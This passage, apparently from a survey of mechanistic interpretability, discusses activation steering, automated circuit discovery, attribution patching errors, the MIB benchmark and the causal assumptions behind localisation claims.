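The model also did not depend on the layers that gave good control. When Qwen was answering in Chinese, deleting the language component from an early or middle layer changed nothing, and only deleting it from the last layer made the model fall back on English. But adding a push towards English in layer 18 switched the output completely. Like component A in the OR network, layer 18 is sufficient to change the language but not necessary for producing it. Layer 18 is therefore the one to use for changing the language, even though a search that deleted components to find where the model holds its choice of language would have identified the last layer.

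### Forecasting control with a small trial

If location is a poor guide to control, something else might predict control. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of evidence in *Predictive Memory Localization*. They built 3,000 records from multiple-choice and reasoning questions. For each record, they used several methods to find a direction in the activations of Qwen3-1.7B that separates the right answer from a wrong one, then added it at various positive and negative strengths.

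Each record had three kinds of test question. In one record, about a physics experiment, the target question asked how long a measurement would take, the neighbour question asked for a related constant in the same experiment, and the general ability question asked which of Newton's laws describes objects that stay in motion. A good intervention should change how strongly the model prefers the target answer without changing its preferences on the other two questions. The researchers counted a change only if it was larger than 95% of the changes that random directions produced.

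By this standard, the directions did not work very well. At the better of the two layers, the best method moved the target in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions. A direction that separates right from wrong answers usually gives only weak control.

The team then trained a model to predict which interventions would work or cause damage. They scored it with AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a case where the effect occurred above one where it did not, which is 0.5 for guessing.

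| Evidence given to the forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's initial preferences and basic facts about the record and method | 0.686 |
| The same, plus measures of how well the direction separates right from wrong | 0.688 |
| The initial evidence, plus the response to a weak trial at strength 0.1 | 0.848 |

The trial used the same intervention at a lower strength than the effects to be forecast, which were at 0.25 and 0.5. It did not reveal the answer directly, but it would be surprising if it were no help in forecasting. The more informative result is that measures of location added almost nothing, even on datasets or subjects the forecaster had not seen. Results were similar in two other small models. However, Jing and colleagues defined localisation by how well activations separate the answers and did not test whether those activations cause anything, so the result doesn't show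 that causal tracing or path patching would forecast as badly.

The forecasts also helped to choose interventions. For each of 100 new records, a program ran two weak trials, then either picked a strength or did not intervene. When the aim was to suppress an answer, the program damaged neighbouring answers in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for one fixed strength, and it did not intervene 45% of the time. These results concern the model's preference between two given answers. When the model wrote freely, the interventions did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

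### Training only the located layers

Steering has to run every time the model does, so an engineer may prefer to change the weights. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing didn't show where to edit a fact. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, asked a similar question about AI agents' habit of asking for information already in front of them. For example, an agent told to "ship the Sam draft" asks which draft to send, even though the workspace has exactly one draft for Sam. A program standing in for a human supervisor marked these failures, and people checked its verdicts.

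The study covered five models that sometimes asked needless questions and sometimes acted at once: Qwen2.5-3B, Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-3-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4. In each, the researchers found a direction at one layer that separated asking from acting. Setting the activation's position along that direction beyond its typical value for acting turned 72% to 100% of needless questions into actions. The researchers tested random directions only with a milder change. Random directions flipped no questions at those layers, while the milder change along the found direction flipped 12% to 20% in four of the models and 75% in Phi-4.

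At the stronger setting, steering reversed all 24 of Phi-4's decisions to ask a needless question, though it hardly ever changed the model's signs. Resistance to steering is therefore not a fixed property of a model. Phi-4 asked needlessly much less often than the other models, and its activations put those requests closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous, so its decisions to ask may have been less firm.

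In the other four models, the activations represented the request as clear even when the model asked for clarification. Changing that representation had almost no effect on the decision about whether to ask in the two models where the team tried it. A researcher who found the representation with a probe and tried to improve it would have been working on something that was already correct.

The team then fine-tuned each model on corrected examples in two ways, changing either only the layers around the located decision or all layers. A version passed if it at least halved both the supervisor's interventions and the total cost of supervision, while keeping most of the model's legitimate questions and its general abilities. The table shows the number of training runs that passed.

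| Model | Located layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, fine-tuning every layer made the model ask too few questions even when a request was truly ambiguous, and training only the located layers avoided this. In Gemma, training only the located layers made the model stop asking questions altogether. Full and restricted fine-tuning differ in how many layers they train as well as which ones, so the better result in Qwen may come partly from training fewer weights.

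In an experiment with Gemma, the model could not learn the corrections with 3 trainable layers, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It learned to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones only when 18 of its 26 layers were trainable. This suggests that although a few layers around the decision can be enough to switch it in a single run, teaching a model when to switch may require training many more layers.

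Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which version would perform better. Their first rule was that restricted training works when the direction for asking has little overlap with a direction for the style of the reply. Qwen and Gemma fitted this rule, but OLMo had the least overlap and its restricted version failed. Their second rule was that the decision has to be located late in the network. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted that the restricted version would pass every test, and the second predicted that it would lose too many legitimate questions. In the first run it kept enough of those questions but did not reduce the cost of supervision enough, so both predictions were wrong. The team had decided in advance when to stop revising the rules, and did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

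## How localisation claims are checked across many tasks

The rules for predicting when restricted training works fitted a few models but failed on the next. To test such rules on many models and tasks, researchers need programs that find circuits automatically and scores for comparing the results.

### Searching the connections automatically

Wang and colleagues found the name circuit in GPT-2 Small by path patching, choosing each next receiver by hand. A head can pass information to any head in a later layer, so the model's 144 heads alone have 9,504 possible connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a program that tests the connections automatically. It treats the network as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges.

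1. Choose a score, such as the logit difference, and a threshold τ.
2. Start at the output and take one connection that feeds into it. Replace what this connection carries with its value from a corrupted run.
3. Measure how much the score changes. If the change is smaller than τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move to the components at the other end of the surviving connections and repeat, until the search reaches the input.

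A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), gives the effect of the connection from component *i* to component *j* as

*s*ᵢⱼ = *M*(model) − *M*(model with the connection *i* → *j* patched)

where *M* is the score. If the logit difference is 3.50 before the patch and 3.48 after it, the effect is 0.02, and a threshold of 0.05 would remove the connection.

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), ACDC rediscovered the name circuit and another circuit first found by hand, which GPT-2 uses to complete a range of years with a later year. But ACDC handles redundant parts badly, because it deletes one connection before testing the next. In the OR network from the first section, corrupting A changes nothing while B is still on, so ACDC deletes A. B is then the only input keeping C on, so ACDC keeps B. If it had tested B first, it would have kept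 A instead. Either circuit reproduces the behaviour but leaves out half of the mechanism.

### Estimating a patch from its gradient

ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by using the gradient, which is the slope of the score with respect to each activation. One backward pass, the same operation that training uses, computes the slope for every activation at once. If an activation changes by δ between the two runs, the estimate is

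estimated effect = gradient × δ

For a component with many activations, the experimenter adds up the products. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied this method to every connection, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the value being patched. Suppose a head's output is a single number *a*, which is 4 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A later head turns it into an attention share, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), and the score is ten times that share. Patching in the corrupted value lowers the score from 9.82 to 5.00, so the true effect is −4.82. But the slope of the score at *a* = 4 is only 0.177, so the estimate is 0.177 × (−4) = −0.71. This makes the first head look about one-seventh as important as it is, because the later head's attention share was already close to its maximum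 of 1.

A better approximation also uses the curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes:

estimated effect = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

Here the curvature is −0.170, so the correction is ½ × (−0.170) × 16 = −1.36. Applying the formula in several smaller steps, and remeasuring the slope and curvature at each one, gets even closer.

| Method | Effect in the example |
|---|---|
| Exact patch | −4.82 |
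| Gradient only | −0.71 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | −2.07 |
| Gradient and curvature, two steps | −4.39 |

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, showed that most of the error in real models comes from curvature of this kind, in the layers after the patched component. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the component itself. Across three models, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the full-network value takes one extra backward pass for each correction.

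The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

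In Pythia-410M, the patch moves activations so far that the slope and curvature at the starting point predict its effect poorly, and a single correction overshoots. On factual prompts, the task causal tracing was designed for, even the best correction leaves an error of about half the range. A ranking of components for factual recall based on gradients alone is therefore likely to be partly wrong.

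Even small errors can change a circuit when a cut-off decides which heads belong to it. Head 4.11, one of the previous token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, ranked 7th among GPT-2's heads by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. A list of the top 20 heads by attribution patching would have left it out. The correction moved it up to 12th.

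Zhang and Wang also propose a warning sign, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. In the made-up example it is 1.36/0.71, or about 1.9, and for head 4.11 it was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. These false alarms do little harm, because a researcher can correct every flagged estimate.

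Researchers can also use patterns in the errors to correct them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction. They patched a small sample of components exactly, took the median error, and adjusted the remaining estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exact patches of the components that looked most important. The estimate for a given component also tends to be wrong in the same direction across prompts, so averaging over more prompts doesn't remove the error. The team learned each component's typical error from a few prompts, which let them cut the error in its average effect on factual prompts by 75% to 79%.

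Both corrections bring the estimates closer to the results of exactly patching single components. They don't show that the chosen components work together as a circuit, and even exact patching can miss a backup head.

### A benchmark for localisation methods

Researchers had usually tested each method on its own tasks, with its own scores. *MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on the same tasks with the same scores. One track covers methods that search for a circuit, and the other covers methods that search for an algorithm's variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark in detail and reports the results of a competition built on it.

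Both tracks use four tasks: the name task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The variable track adds a fifth, in which the model recalls a city's country, continent or language. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% right. Every prompt has a fixed partner prompt that supplies the corrupted activations. Final scores come from hidden test prompts, which for the name task contain names and objects that never appear in the public data.

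Each method in the circuit track produces nine circuits, ranging in size from at most 0.1% of the model's connections to at most half. The benchmark computes each circuit's faithfulness, normalised so that the full model scores 1, and combines the nine values into two scores. The first is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, which is higher for circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The second is the area between that curve and 1, which is lower for circuits that match the full model more closely. A set of circuits with a faithfulness of 1.5 at every size would do well on the first score, with roughly 1.5, but poorly on the second, with 0.5. A circuit can overshoot like this by leaving out parts that suppress the right answer, such as the negative name movers.

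In *MIB*, attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to switch off did best. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, attribution patching had a distance from the model of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for a random choice of connections. The distance rose to 0.29 when the researchers used average activations to calculate the estimates but still tested the circuits with activations from the partner prompts. A circuit chosen using one ablation method thus does worse under another, as Miller and colleagues had found by hand.

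Three teams entered the circuit track of the competition. One averaged the scores of several methods, which gave the strongest preference for the right answer. Another filtered out connections that seemed helpful on one sample of prompts and harmful on another. This gave some of the closest matches to the full model, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, far worse than 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner, since the best method depends on the score. Several teams also submitted results for only a few models, so the comparison is incomplete.

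A higher faithfulness score doesn't prove that a method found the parts the model uses, as the competing XOR circuits showed. One part of the benchmark addresses this with InterpBench, a set of transformers that researchers trained to contain circuits they had chosen. The best method scored 0.81 on these models and random selection scored 0.44. Researchers can't run this check on Llama or Gemma because they don't know their correct circuits.

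The variable track tests how well a method locates a variable of a given algorithm inside a model, scored by interchange intervention accuracy. *MIB* found that methods trained on the variable they are meant to locate, such as distributed alignment search (DAS), did best. Sparse autoencoder features did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. For a city's continent in Gemma, for example, average accuracy across layers was 75% with DAS, 66% with selected ordinary dimensions and 64% with selected autoencoder features.

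The hardest variable to locate was the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Even at its best layer, DAS scored 35% on it in Gemma and 65% in Llama, but at least 95% in both models on the answer to a multiple-choice question. Either the methods missed the variable or these models add without using such a variable, and the benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

The only team that entered the variable track of the competition modified DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. This raised the average accuracy for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Sutter and colleagues had shown that a flexible enough map can find any variable in any network, so this gain might come from the map rather than the model. That is less worrying here because the team used the extra layers only in training, and a simpler version with a single nonlinear function did about as well. Arad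 and colleagues still ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the variables are really there.

### Two settings that decide the verdict

A benchmark fixes choices that researchers otherwise make themselves, and in one case two of those choices were enough to reverse the conclusion. When a prompt doesn't name a programming language, code models tend to write Python. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) asked whether a small group of components produces a model's choice of language. They studied ten open models (five base models and their instruction-tuned versions), with Rust, C# and PHP as the alternatives to Python.

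The main prompts came in 64 pairs. Each prompt showed a short function in Python or the other language and ended with a comment naming that language, so the next token had to begin a new function. The score was the probability of tokens that open a function in the other language minus the probability of tokens that open one in Python, so it could range from −1 to 1.

1. Ablate every head and MLP block in turn on the prompt in the other language, and keep the *k* components whose removal lowers the score most. This number *k* is the search budget.
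2. Copy those components' activations into the run on the Python prompt. Add them one at a time, the most effective first, until the circuit has 90% of the effect of the whole set.
3. Do the same with 30 random sets of the same size. Call the behaviour localised only if the circuit beats them by a statistically significant margin in the right direction, after correcting for the number of tests.

With a budget of 12, the test found a localised circuit in 1 of the 15 combinations of base model and language. With a budget of 40, it found one in 6 of 15. Only Rust in CodeLlama-7B passed at both budgets.

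The larger budget did not always produce a larger circuit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the PHP circuit found with the larger budget had four components and moved the score by 1.25, enough to make the model prefer PHP on a Python prompt. The PHP circuit found with the smaller budget moved the score by −0.01. The four components were presumably not all ranked in the top 12, since the first step ranks components by whether they are necessary and the second tests whether they are sufficient.

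The count of six also overstates how much the larger budget found. Four of the six circuits reliably beat random sets but moved the score by less than 0.07. The Python prompts started between about −0.7 and −0.9, so these shifts were too small to change the language.

Changing the prompts had an even larger effect. The gap in the score between paired prompts averaged about 1.6 on the main set. With 128 pairs of real functions instead, the gap was 0.012 or less, and no circuit passed in any of ten combinations. The real functions usually end at a point where no keyword is likely in any language, so there was almost nothing to localise. The main prompts force a choice of language, so it can be measured cleanly, but the size of the result is a poor guide to how strongly a model favours Python in a developer's files.

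Some circuits had statistically significant effects in the wrong direction. Copying C# activations into CodeLlama's Python run made it more certain of Python. In every such case, the search had failed to find a small circuit and returned all its candidates, including late MLP blocks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a late activation from the middle of a C# function is so out of place after a Python comment that the model defaults to its most confident continuation, which is Python. They recommend reporting localisation as a curve over budgets instead of a single result. Their study tested only two budgets, which give the ends of such a curve.

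### What an intervention supports

Even a circuit that passes at every budget supports only some causal claims. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. The paper's example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

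| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do some activations predict refusal? | Refusal is readable from this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new ways of tricking the model |
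| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model wrongly complied, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have worked on this prompt | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Probes give evidence about association, the first rung of Pearl's ladder of causation, and activation patching gives evidence about intervention, the second. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often describe a successful patch with a claim from the third rung, counterfactuals, such as "this is the circuit for refusal". The patch shows only that the components are sufficient to shift the output on average.

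Joshi and colleagues count necessity as a counterfactual claim because it concerns what would have happened on a given input without the component. An experimenter can check this in a network by ablating the component and rerunning the same prompt, but still has to decide what to put in place of the missing activation and what else to hold fixed. Such decisions greatly changed the measured faithfulness of the name circuit. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching a transformer gives a true counterfactual.

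A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The study inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording more than error.

Some researchers, including Neel Nanda, would reply that a method needs only to work on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a test task is evidence about other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. Their argument is persuasive when an engineer wants to rely on a localisation in new situations, but it matters less for someone who can test every case they care about.

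### Assumptions that papers leave out

An intervention identifies a mechanism only if certain assumptions hold. Lin and Liu (2026) list the assumptions behind the common methods in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, and argue that researchers report a good score instead of defending those assumptions.

| Method | Usual evidence | Assumption it does not test |
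|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The patch did not work through a dormant or parallel route |
| Steering with autoencoder features | Activating a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own basic units |
| Distributed alignment search | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real match and not a by-product of training the map |
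| Probing with ablation | Removing a representation changes behaviour | The ablation removed all of it, and it was in one place |

There is already evidence against the second assumption. Lin and Liu cite work by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, including those on the name circuit, Alpaca and dormant pathways, to see how often researchers state such assumptions. None had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three did so in part. The two that did distinguish them were both written to criticise existing methods.

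A second audit covered 30 papers with two coders. Again none had such a section, and between 19 and 26 substituted a score for an assumption, depending on how the researchers settled the coders' disagreements. But the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell what the main texts contained. They also agreed only weakly on whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26).

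The larger audit is therefore weak evidence, and the smaller one covers a hand-picked sample that one person coded. The smaller audit can also be too strict, because a paper can test an assumption without giving it a section. It records no test that could have counted against the name circuit, but Wang and colleagues' completeness test comes close to being one, and they reported that the circuit failed its hardest version.

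Lin and Liu want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the others failed. Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. Econometricians already follow a similar convention. Lin and Liu accept that such statements could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for real tests.

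### Confidence bounds and the population of interventions

Statistics can't supply the missing assumptions, but it can make a reported score more reliable. Researchers typically run a few thousand interventions, watch the average as it comes in, and sometimes stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes bounds that remain valid under this practice. The claim must first name two populations, one of inputs and one of interventions. The quantity of interest is then

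θ = average score over inputs drawn from the first population and interventions drawn from the second

with every score between 0 and 1. If the researcher fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, a standard 95% interval extends √(ln 40 / 2*n*) either side of the measured average. For 2,000 tests, that is 0.030.

This interval fails if the researcher checks after every test and stops at a favourable moment, because each check is another chance to be misled. A simple interval that allows for unlimited checking extends 0.070 either side of the estimate. Asiaee's sharper method keeps a separate imaginary account for each possible value of θ, starting at 1, and uses it to bet that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method rules out any value whose account reaches 20. When the scores vary little, it rules out wrong values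 quickly.

Asiaee tested this on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 Small by restoring the circuits' attention heads in a corrupted run. After 2,000 tests, the interval extended about 0.005 either side of the estimate. It took 102 tests to show that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the clean behaviour, compared with 1,875 using the simple interval.

Three name mover heads passed the same 90% mark in 110 tests, averaging 0.964 against 0.972 for the 13 heads. But restoring late heads also restores the effects of earlier ones, so a tight bound on the score doesn't show that the three heads form a complete circuit. Asiaee also counts any result above 1 as 1, which hides overshooting.

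The choice of interventions affected the conclusion more than the choice of interval. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee then replaced some of the kept units' activations with those from another image, in both the original network and the simplified version, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. When each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 tests were enough to show agreement of at least 90%. The same version agreed only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

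Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The simplified network behaves like the original under mild interventions but not under severe ones, so a claim that the two behave alike should specify the kind of intervention. It should also specify the population of inputs. Kumar and colleagues' two sets of prompts define two populations, and a bound calculated on one would give no guarantee for the other.

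Researchers often want to look for failures instead of sampling at random. Asiaee allows this if the program reweights the results. If the search draws one kind of intervention twice as often as it occurs in the stated population, each of those results counts half. In the digit experiments, searching for failures found them faster but took longer to confirm a high score. Someone who scans many components and reports the best must also use a stricter error rate for each one. Testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small at an overall error rate of 5% means allowing each head 0.035%.

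Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification. More prompts would have narrowed the interval around the effect of Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 Small, but would not have shown that the model could do without that block.
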